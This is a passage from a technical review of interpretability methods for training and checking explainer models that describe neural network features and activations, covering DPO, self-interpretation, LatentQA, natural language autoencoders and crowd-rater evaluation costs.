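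5. The explainer trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred description more likely and the rejected one less likely.

For one pair, the quantity that DPO minimises is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred description and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer gives a description, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this round of training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the explainer stays to its earlier version. He et al. run two rounds of training, and the explainer from the first round writes the candidate descriptions for the second.

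The score comes from real activations, so there is no trained simulator that could learn a private code. But a language model still has to interpret the description to write the matching texts.

He and colleagues also tested the descriptions by having three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features and decide which of two texts would activate the feature. One text activated it strongly, and the other was similar in meaning but did not activate it. The table also gives an automatic result for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This is the share of texts written from a description that raise the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum.

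| Source of the descriptions | Texts that activate the feature | Correct human answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 33.9% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 43.7 |

Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The default labels, which are also SAEExplainer's training labels, did only a little better than guessing. SAEExplainer's large improvement over them is good evidence that an explainer trained on a machine score can produce descriptions people can use. Its lead over Claude is only three features out of 50, too few to be sure of a real difference. The human test also left out the version of SAEExplainer trained only on the labels, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preference training.

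The first round of DPO raised the explainer's score by 20 percentage points on an automatic test of whether texts matching the description activate the feature more than unrelated texts do. It raised the score by only 5 points on another automatic test, which checks whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. The first test is close to what the explainer was trained on, while its training did not directly encourage doing well on the second.

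### Descriptions that become too narrow

SAEExplainer's scoring requires only one of four texts to activate the feature strongly, and it doesn't penalize omissions. If a feature responds to several things, a description that names only the one that activates it most can get full marks. Choi and colleagues' score tends to miss roughly the opposite error, a description that covers too much.

He and colleagues found signs of this when they compared two, six and ten candidates per feature. Each increase raised the share of activating texts but lowered the score on the test of the model's output. They concluded that selecting for the highest activation makes descriptions narrower, and settled on six candidates as a compromise.

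The explainer's description of one feature clearly improved over the course of training. After learning from the labels, the explainer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten texts written from this description activated the feature strongly. After one round of DPO, it wrote about shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and eight of ten texts activated the feature strongly. After the second round, it wrote about building and commissioning ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all ten did. Readers can't tell from the perfect score whether the feature also responds to ships of other navies, because texts written from the final description would seldom be about them.

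Training can also lead an explainer to write long lists of keywords. SAEExplainer describes one feature as responding to the Dart programming language, then names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text that combined nearly all of these activated the feature at 135.5, well above its recorded maximum of 80.6. He and colleagues take such results as confirming the description. But the high activation shows only that something in the list matters, not which part. To find out, one could remove the keywords from the text one at a time and measure the activation again, which would take little extra work.

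The initial labels still matter when preference training follows. With 15,000 features in total, He and colleagues got better results from using 10,000 for the initial labels and the same 5,000 for both rounds of DPO than from using 5,000 for the initial labels and 5,000 new features for each round. A weak explainer writes poor candidate descriptions, and preference training can use only those candidates. If human labels have a role in this kind of training, they are probably more useful in the first stage than in the later rounds.

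### Other scores to train on

Researchers have begun to use similar methods to explain things other than neurons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It tests each proposed explanation by changing the answers and measuring whether the reward changes as predicted, and then applies DPO. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to explain their own behaviour. It scores each explanation by how well a separate simulator can predict the behaviour from it, so this score could have the same drift as the simulation score for neurons.

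Readability is a greater concern when the score doesn't depend on ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activations at a single token in text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. Any code that both models learned could earn a high reward, and the researchers point out that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even related to the activations in meaning.

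Two precautions help keep the descriptions readable. Both models first learn from ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty during later training discourages the describing model from moving too far from its starting point. The constant $\beta$ in DPO has a similar effect to this penalty. The descriptions can still be false, for example when a text mentions a historical dynasty and the description names a king who appears nowhere in the text.

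## Training a model to describe activations directly, with few labels

MILAN and the explainers that Choi and colleagues trained describe a neuron from its exemplars. SAEExplainer and the explainers by Li and colleagues instead receive the feature's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Once trained, they can describe a new feature without anyone searching a text collection for exemplars.

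The directions come from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. A direction's activation on a token is its dot product with that token's vector. In early experiments, Li and colleagues also tried features from other parts of the target model, but the explainers described these poorly. They suspect that a vector has to come from the same kind of location in the target model as the one where it enters the explainer. MLP neurons are in one of these other parts, so these methods currently suit sparse autoencoder features better than neurons.

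### Asking an untrained model

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. In *SelfIE* (2024), the target model explains its own activations without any training or data collection. A common version of this method uses a prompt such as 'What is the meaning of "X"? The meaning of "X" is'. The researcher replaces the embedding of X with the vector $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction to be explained and $\alpha$ is a chosen scale, and lets the model finish the sentence. This can work because the residual stream starts with the embeddings, so vectors from later layers are at least in the same space.

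Patchscopes, also from 2024, is a more general framework that includes SelfIE as a special case. It takes an activation from any layer and token, transforms it if necessary, and inserts it at any layer and token of another prompt.

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to SAE features in *Self-explaining SAE features*. Their descriptions were comparable to Neuronpedia's, but Neuronpedia had used GPT-3.5, a fairly weak model, and the researchers were not confident that others should prefer their method. The main difficulty is choosing the scale $\alpha$. The right value differs between features, the usable range is often narrow, and outside it the model still writes fluent definitions that have nothing to do with the feature.

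Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give an example, which they admit to having picked for effect. The feature responds to code that handles events, such as a click on a button. The last column gives the share of texts written from each description that activated the feature:

| Source | Description | Texts that activate the feature |
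|---|---|---|
| Existing label | "The assistant should complete a code snippet" | 2% |
| Untrained, scale 1 | a small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| Untrained, scale 2 | a device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained, scale 3 | a formal meeting or gathering | 3% |
| Trained, scales 1 to 3 | event handlers and callback functions in code | 98–100% |

The prompt's wording also matters. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted averaged activations from scientific documents into a prompt for Qwen3-4B. When prompted for the document's topic, the model responded that the document was empty. A prompt that only introduced a scientific abstract produced some information about the topic, but 100 of the 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

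### Training on existing descriptions

Li and colleagues keep the same arrangement and train the explainer. They insert the vector at the embedding layer, ask what it means, and adjust the explainer's weights to make an existing description more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(d_t \mid d_{<t},\, \Pi_\ell v,\, \ell)$$

Here $d_t$ is the $t$-th token of the description, $d_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\ell$ is the layer the feature comes from. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$ maps the target's vectors to the size of the explainer's vectors when the two differ, and training adjusts it along with the explainer.

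The target model is Llama-3.1-8B. The features are those of Llama Scope, about 131,000 per layer, with Neuronpedia's machine-written labels as the descriptions. One layer had no labels, which leaves 31 layers and about 4 million features. The researchers held out 50 features per layer, 1,550 in total, and tested each explainer in three ways:

- On held-out features, a language model judged how similar the new description was to the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator trained with Choi and colleagues' method scored the description against real activations.
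- On whole activations, the explainer received the complete residual stream vector at one token of web text, a mixture of many features.
- On activation differences, it received the difference between the vectors for two matching sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

The last two tests have no reference labels, so only the simulation score applies. All scores are multiplied by 100.

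| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulation | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared matrix | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrix | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
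| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour method scores 58.5 just by copying the label of the most similar training feature, evidently because many of the 4 million features closely resemble others. The trained Llama does much more than copy labels.

The advantage over the untrained method, SelfIE, is much smaller on whole activations, where the trained model scores 49.7 and SelfIE scores 43.3. The comparison favours SelfIE, because Li and colleagues report its best result over five scales. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same labels, scores only 21.1, less than half of untrained Llama's score. Qwen had apparently learned to recognise this set of features but not to interpret Llama's vectors in general.

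### How far a thousand labels per layer go

Li and colleagues also trained on 1,024 features per layer, which is 0.8% of the total. They report the results as a share of each method's final score: 71% to 89% for Llama-3.1-8B, 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B and 55% to 75% for nearest neighbour. Converting these percentages back into scores (calculated, so approximate) allows a comparison with SelfIE, which needs no labels:

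| Method | Features, judge | Features, simulation | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all labels | 76 | 45 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8% of labels | 54 | 36 | 44 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.8% of labels | 25 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbour, 0.8% of labels | 32 | 19 | 21 | 14 |
| SelfIE, no labels, best of five scales | 40 | 36 | 43 | 21 |

With few labels, a model that explains itself does far better than the two alternatives that also need labels. It roughly matches nearest neighbour trained on over a hundred times as many. It reaches 80% of its final simulation score, but untrained SelfIE already reaches 81%. On held-out features, the first thousand labels per layer make the explainer's single answer about as good as the best of five untrained ones. This is a modest gain, though it removes the need to score five answers. The gains are clearest in similarity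 to the labels and on activation differences.

Writing 1,024 labels by hand for each of 31 layers would take 31,744 descriptions, about half as many as people wrote for MILAN. At the Llama expert's pace of 3.6 minutes each, that is about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. Crowd workers would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000 if paid only for the time it takes to read the excerpts, based on the earlier estimate of $0.32 to $0.64 per description. A well-funded group could therefore collect these labels, but no published study appears to have trained an explainer of this kind on human labels.

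Fewer labels might be enough, because labels from one layer seem to help with others. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from the question or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the tokens in the answers stayed the same. Pepper and colleagues trained a single explainer on vectors from the middle half of a model's layers without giving it the layer number, and it worked for all of those layers. Someone with a budget for 5,000 human labels could reasonably spread them over several layers, though how good the result would be is unknown.

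### What the labels teach

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter that transforms the vector before it goes in. The simplest useful one is

$$f(v) = \alpha v + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every feature. For Llama-3.1-8B this makes 4,097 trainable numbers. The table gives the loss on held-out Llama Scope labels, where lower is better:

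| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none, $f(v) = v$ | 0 | 4.83 |
| scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| scale and $b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| scale, $b$ and a limited matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| full matrix and $b$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

About 85% of the best adapter's improvement comes from $b$, which can't contain information about any particular feature. Without a feature vector, $b$ makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the labels. An adapter trained on labels in capital letters produced accurate descriptions in capitals. An explainer therefore learns largely from labels how to write a feature description, while the target model already contains most of the ability to interpret the vector. This fits Li and colleagues' results with few labels, where similarity to the labels rose much more than the simulation score.

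The full matrix does worse than the limited one because it memorises the training labels, on which its loss is only 0.64. More flexible explainers can therefore need more labels, although the published adapters were also trained on tens of thousands, even though they are small.

### Whether an explainer can be better than its labels

Li and colleagues' explainer beat its own labels on simulation, probably because training averages out some of their mistakes. Which mistakes it can remove depends on whether they are random. Suppose that the label for feature $i$ is

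$$y_i = g(v_i) + s(v_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the correct description, $s$ is an error that the labelling model makes regularly for features of this kind, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an accident of that one label. Descriptions aren't numbers, but the reasoning carries over. An explainer trained on many features can't predict the accidents, so it learns something close to $g + s$. It loses the random errors and keeps the regular ones, such as naming a topic when the feature responds to a spelling.

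The explainer scored 1.8 points higher than the labels, but this is weak evidence on its own. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, and the simulator was trained to interpret descriptions using Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to an explainer that writes in the most typical style of those labels. The explainers based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B scored below the labels.

Pepper and colleagues have better evidence, because they measured real activations. For features of Llama-3.3-70B, each method supplied six candidate descriptions. The researchers kept the best candidate for each feature and scored it again with a fresh random seed, which prevents lucky scores from inflating the result:

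| Source of the six candidates | Written texts that activate the feature | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with scale and $b$ | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Adapter with a limited matrix as well | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Label repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 48.1% | 0.538 |

F1 combines precision and recall in recognising which excerpts activate the feature. The paper's summary compares 70% with 50%, but the 50% comes from repeating one label six times, which gives no alternatives to choose from. The paraphrases are a fairer comparison, and the lead over them is about nine points. The lead is also smaller for the 8B model, where the best adapter only equalled the Llama Scope labels on detection, with 0.722 each.

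The formula also suggests that human labels are worth buying to correct the machine's systematic errors, which more machine labels would not remove. At the crowd's hourly wage of $9.60, an expert description costs about $0.58, compared with a tenth of a cent for a recent machine label (calculated). If machine labels had only random errors, averaging the 500 or more that the same money would buy would probably help more than one careful human description. A small set of human labels, for features that the machine tends to misdescribe, could be added at the end of training. This experiment would cost much less than labelling 32,000 features.

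### Does a model have special access to itself?

Li and colleagues propose the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The comparison with Qwen3-8B seems to support this, as does the result for the 70B Llama, which is more capable than the target model but no better at explaining it.

A simpler account is that an explainer works well when its own vectors mean roughly the same as the target's. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same design and very similar training, explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself, even though it has no access to the target's internals beyond the vectors it receives. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between each explainer's activations and the target's along the target's own features. It was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.89 for the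 Instruct version, 0.54 for the 70B model with its prepared matrix and almost zero for Qwen. The explainers' scores on whole activations fall in the same order.

The 70B model scored 12.6 on whole activations when its matrix started with random values, and 33.8 when the matrix started with values already fitted to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's own. The explainer had the same access to the target in both cases, so a better translation might close more of the gap.

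The strict form of the hypothesis fails when Gemma-2-9B is the target. The Instruct version got a judge score of 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction training outweighed the slight mismatch in activations. They also recognise that similarity plays a role in the Llama results, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

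Their other experiments provide evidence for a different kind of self-knowledge. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and trained explainers to predict what it would answer if the hint were removed. The Qwen explainer predicted the exact answer 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the Llama explainer. This task doesn't require translating a vector, but a model can do well at it by working out how it would answer the question, without inspecting its internal computations.

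For someone who only wants feature descriptions, the best candidates for the explainer under either account are the target model and its close relatives, preferably including a version trained to follow instructions.

### Questions with answers known in advance

The methods so far need descriptions of features. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, instead trains an explainer on activations whose content is already known from the prompt that produced them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a commercial language model writes a control prompt, for example one that gives the target model a persona, together with questions and answers about it. The target model processes the prompt, and the explainer learns to answer the questions from the resulting activations.

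One common test is to ask an explainer for facts about something mentioned in the input, such as the currency of a country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that this test doesn't require activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an explainer trained on LatentQA averaged 64% over six kinds of fact. The same model without this training also averaged 64% when given the input text instead of the activations. Patchscopes averaged 38%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. For most kinds of fact, this worked about as well as LatentQA.

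An explainer may recover the input from the activations and then answer using what it learned in its own training. In tests with questions that the explainer could answer but the target model couldn't, the explainer tended to give its own answers, which would mislead anyone studying what the target has learned. This problem is less serious for a single feature's direction, because the direction doesn't come from one particular input and its description can be tested on new text.

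*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and checkpoint. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained their own working versions, so the problem may be more with the release than with the method.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add classification tasks and web text to LatentQA's training data. On the web text, the explainer must predict the tokens before or after a stretch of activations, which needs no labels because the text itself is the answer. They tested the explainers on tasks far from their training. In one, they had trained a model to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word such as "tree" without saying it, and the explainer named the word from the model's activations. Even explainers with narrow training did fairly well on these tasks, and each added kind of data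 helped. The secret word is a better test than a country's currency because it never appears in the text, although the explainer could still guess it from the hints.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that these explainers are generally hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the surrounding text. It also criticizes the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task, and recommends using better conversations and taking activations from several layers and tokens. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised task, which nobody has found yet.

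Activation Oracles can also describe features when trained on feature labels. Pepper and colleagues trained small oracles this way, and 62.3% of the texts written from their descriptions activated the feature, compared with 59.2% for an adapter, so changing the model's weights brought little benefit over changing its input.

### Predicting text and reconstructing activations

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses only web text as supervision in the first stage of training. An encoder compresses the target model's activations into a few active concepts, chosen from a large learned set, and a decoder uses these concepts to predict the text that follows. The paper measures how interpretable the concepts are and how much they cover, and compares them with sparse autoencoder features. Without an additional loss to keep concepts from becoming permanently inactive, both measures levelled off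 or declined during training.

The decoder can be trained and used without written descriptions of its concepts. But someone still has to label the units afterwards before people can read the concepts, as with sparse autoencoder features.

Natural language autoencoders, the paired describing and reconstructing models of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, replace the concepts with ordinary text. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

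$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. After the initial training on Claude's summaries, the FVE is 0.3 to 0.4. Training by reconstruction raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The summaries are a kind of machine-written label, but they describe the text up to the token rather than the activation, so producing them requires no interpretability work. Training without them was unstable because the describing model had never received such vectors as input and produced nonsense.

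The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6's score on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well in all five settings, so these tests have the same weakness as LatentQA's.

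A more convincing test changed the target model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

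Training did not reduce the rate of false claims in the descriptions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that appear only once. On average, removing a true claim harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too inconsistent to tell whether a single claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on a phrase that states something false.

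A high reconstruction score can also come from copying the input text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the describing model activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. The descriptions then repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The describing model could therefore get most of the score by copying, without interpreting anything, although the paper's other tests didn't suggest that copying had done much damage yet.

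*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works, without retraining, on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model with little loss of FVE, much as Llama-3-8B could explain Llama-3.1-8B.

### Describing features without any feature labels

LatentQA, Activation Oracles in their usual form and natural language autoencoders all describe what a model represents at particular tokens. But explaining a feature requires describing it across all inputs. Pepper and colleagues tested whether training on known inputs transfers to describing features in this way.

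They ran the prompt "Tell me about" with nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics and subtracted the average activation from each result, which leaves a vector for the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions per topic, for roughly $300 in total. An adapter trained on these pairs never saw a sparse autoencoder feature. These are its results on Llama Scope features for the 8B model:

| Source of the descriptions | Written texts that activate the feature | Detection (F1) |
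|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 39.3% | 0.519 |
| Adapter trained on Llama Scope labels | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Existing labels | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 30.1% | 0.577 |

The topic adapter did slightly better than the existing labels on the first measure, without using any of them, but worse than the untrained method on the second. Each of its training descriptions names one specific topic, so it probably describes features too narrowly, naming a topic that does activate the feature but missing much of the other text that also does. Adding a modest number of real feature labels after the Wikipedia training might correct this.

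## Using people to check descriptions instead of writing them

When a model writes the descriptions, people can check a sample of them to estimate how many are right. A budget that would pay for labelling only a small part of a network is therefore enough to estimate the quality of the descriptions for the whole network.

People still have to do some of the checking because every automatic score relies on another model. The simulation score uses a language model to interpret the description, and the scores for images use an image generator or SigLIP. If that model and the explainer make the same mistake, a wrong description can get a high score.

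### Why raters need to see more than the strongest images

Crowd studies of neuron descriptions usually show raters the images that activate a neuron most and ask how well a description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this measures only recall, meaning how much of the neuron's firing the description covers. The images that most activate the grass neuron all show grass, so raters would give "grass" the top score, and probably "outdoor scenes" too. They never see the images of plain lawn that leave the neuron inactive, or the images that activate it moderately.

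Oikarinen and colleagues therefore don't ask raters about the neuron at all. Each rater sees a concept and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averages and standard deviations, and $D$ is the whole image collection. This is a simulation score with people replacing the simulator. "Outdoor scenes" now scores badly because it is true of thousands of images on which the grass neuron is inactive.

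A worker earns $0.05 for a set of 15 images and the platform charges another $0.01, so one answer about one image costs $0.004. Checking a single description with three answers for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600, so the researchers needed a way to ask about far fewer images.

### Choosing the images

Picking images at random works badly because most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images. A random sample of 180 has an 84% chance (calculated) of including none from a given class, in which case there is nothing to correlate with the activations.

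*Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of the study, gives some images a higher chance of selection than others. The estimate varies least if this chance is proportional to the size of the image's term in the sum above. Images that activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept have the largest terms. Nobody knows which images contain the concept before asking the raters, so SigLIP makes a preliminary guess. The chance of drawing image $x$ is

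$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

where $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ comes from the activations and SigLIP's guesses, and $p(x)$ is an equal chance of 1 in 50,000. To compensate for the unequal chances, each answer gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$.

Suppose $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is 0.005 for a picture of cows on grass. Then $q$ is about 0.004, which is 200 times the picture's chance under uniform sampling, so the answer for it is weighted by 1/200. A picture that SigLIP wrongly rules out still has a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling, and its answer is weighted by 5 if it is drawn. SigLIP's mistakes therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

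This method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling, but the reduction depends on whether SigLIP can recognise the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* gives results for the 2,048 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% with 180 images. The error stayed at 27% for the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could hardly recognise.

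SigLIP would probably be of little help in checking a mammogram classifier. If no suitable model exists, one can base the chance of selection on the neuron's activation alone. In the researchers' tests, this was less accurate than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling.

### Combining answers from unreliable raters

The raters had all completed over 10,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with an approval rate above 98%, but about 23% of their answers were wrong in a test with images of known classes. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, a single rater with this error rate would wrongly say yes to about 230 of the others.

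*Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' theorem to combine several answers about the same image. If every rater has the same error rate $\eta$, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{P(c=1 \mid R)}{P(c=0 \mid R)} = \frac{P(c=1)}{P(c=0)} \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}}$$

where $R$ stands for the answers, and $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of each. The starting probability $P(c=1)$ is either 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for the image in question. With three raters and $\eta = 0.23$, the probability that the image contains the concept works out as follows:

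| Starting probability | Two of three say yes | All three say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every image | 15% | 66% |
| 90%, from SigLIP | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.1%, from SigLIP | 0.3% | 3.6% |

A majority vote would count all six cases as certain. The Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings for the same accuracy.

The last row shows the drawback of using SigLIP. If SigLIP gives the concept a very low probability, the result hardly changes even when three people all see the concept. This saves money when SigLIP is right, but the check no longer corrects SigLIP's mistakes. The study reports results with both starting probabilities, and those based on 5% are closer to a purely human judgement.

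### What the checking costs

Guided sampling and Bayesian combination together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The final study used 180 images and three raters for each description, at a cost of $2.16 per description. Checking 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 to reach the same accuracy with random images and majority votes.

These figures replace the reduction from $108,000 to $720 reported in the first version, from June 2025. For that version, Oikarinen and colleagues measured a rater error rate of 13% with five neurons. They later measured 23% with ten neurons, and their final study used twice as many images and three raters instead of two.

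The $2.16 pays for 36 tasks of about 15 seconds each, or nine minutes of work. For MILAN, three people took a total of 90 seconds to describe a neuron. Checking one description this thoroughly therefore takes six times as long as writing three, so checking saves work only if it is enough to check a sample of the descriptions.

Even after nine minutes, the score for a single description is rough. According to the supplement, the expected error in the estimated correlation is about 20% with SigLIP's starting probabilities and 25% without them. The errors partly cancel out over 100 neurons, so the method is better suited to comparing explainers than to deciding whether to trust one description.

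### Which descriptions the raters confirmed

The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers. Raters checked only five methods that had done well in the automatic SigLIP test. MILAN had come last in that test on both networks, so its descriptions never reached the raters. These are the average correlations, with standard errors between 0.005 and 0.021:

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Transformer, ratings only | Transformer, with SigLIP |
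|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. With SigLIP's starting probabilities, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant on both networks, but this version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its descriptions. With human ratings alone, the lead is uncertain on ResNet-50 ($p = 0.06$) and could easily be chance on the transformer ($p = 0.43$). Its lead over the other three methods is significant in both cases.

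Describe-and-Dissect's result suggests that the choice of images matters a lot. In the earlier study, raters saw only the strongest images and clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect. Here it has no advantage on either network, though the comparison isn't exact because Oikarinen and colleagues ran it with a different language model. They suggest that descriptions written from the strongest images are too specific, which a rater who sees only those images can't notice.

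They also blame inconsistency for the weak results of the two methods that use large language models. MAIA wrote some of the best descriptions in the study, but for other neurons it missed the concept or answered "Undetermined Selectivity". It was also expensive, at about $0.65 per neuron for ResNet-50 and $1.16 for the transformer.

All the averages are low, but some transformer neurons had descriptions with correlations above 0.5, including a neuron that seems to respond only to mountain goats. ResNet-50 had none that high. One of its neurons responds to both trains and invertebrates, and raters checked only single concepts, so no description in the study could have fitted it well. The study also leaves out early layers and sparse autoencoder features, where the ranking could differ.

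The raters agreed only weakly. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. Some descriptions were hard to apply, but the raters also contributed to the disagreement. On images for the ten test neurons, the crowd's kappa was 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77. A few careful people may therefore be more useful than a crowd. By the formula above, a yes from someone who is wrong 5% of the time provides as much evidence as 2.4 yeses from people who are wrong 23% of the time.

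### Tests that need no raters

In CoSy, their test with generated pictures, Kopf and colleagues report the mean activation difference as well as the AUC:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

A description can be too broad and still get a high AUC. Suppose that half of the ordinary pictures activate the grass neuron at 0 and half at 2, while generated lawns activate it at 3 and generated cows on grass at 9. "Grass" gets a perfect AUC, because every lawn activates the neuron more than any ordinary picture does. But its MAD is only 2, compared with 8 for "cows on grass".

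Kopf and colleagues checked that the generated pictures are a fair substitute for photographs. In four ImageNet classifiers, output neurons responded only slightly more strongly to generated pictures of their class than to real ones. The average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for correct class names and close to 0 for random names.

On the six networks in the main comparison, MILAN's average MAD ranged from −0.1 to 1.1 and CLIP-Dissect's from 1.3 to 5.0. Image generators are bad at drawing abstract descriptions such as MILAN's, so a low score can mean either that the description is wrong or that it is hard to draw.

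CoSy also doesn't detect what a description leaves out. For the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, "dog faces" would score well, since every generated image of a dog face activates the neuron. People who rate a description against the images that activate the neuron most strongly can notice that it omits cupcakes, but not that a description covers too much. Using both methods would catch more errors than repeating either one.

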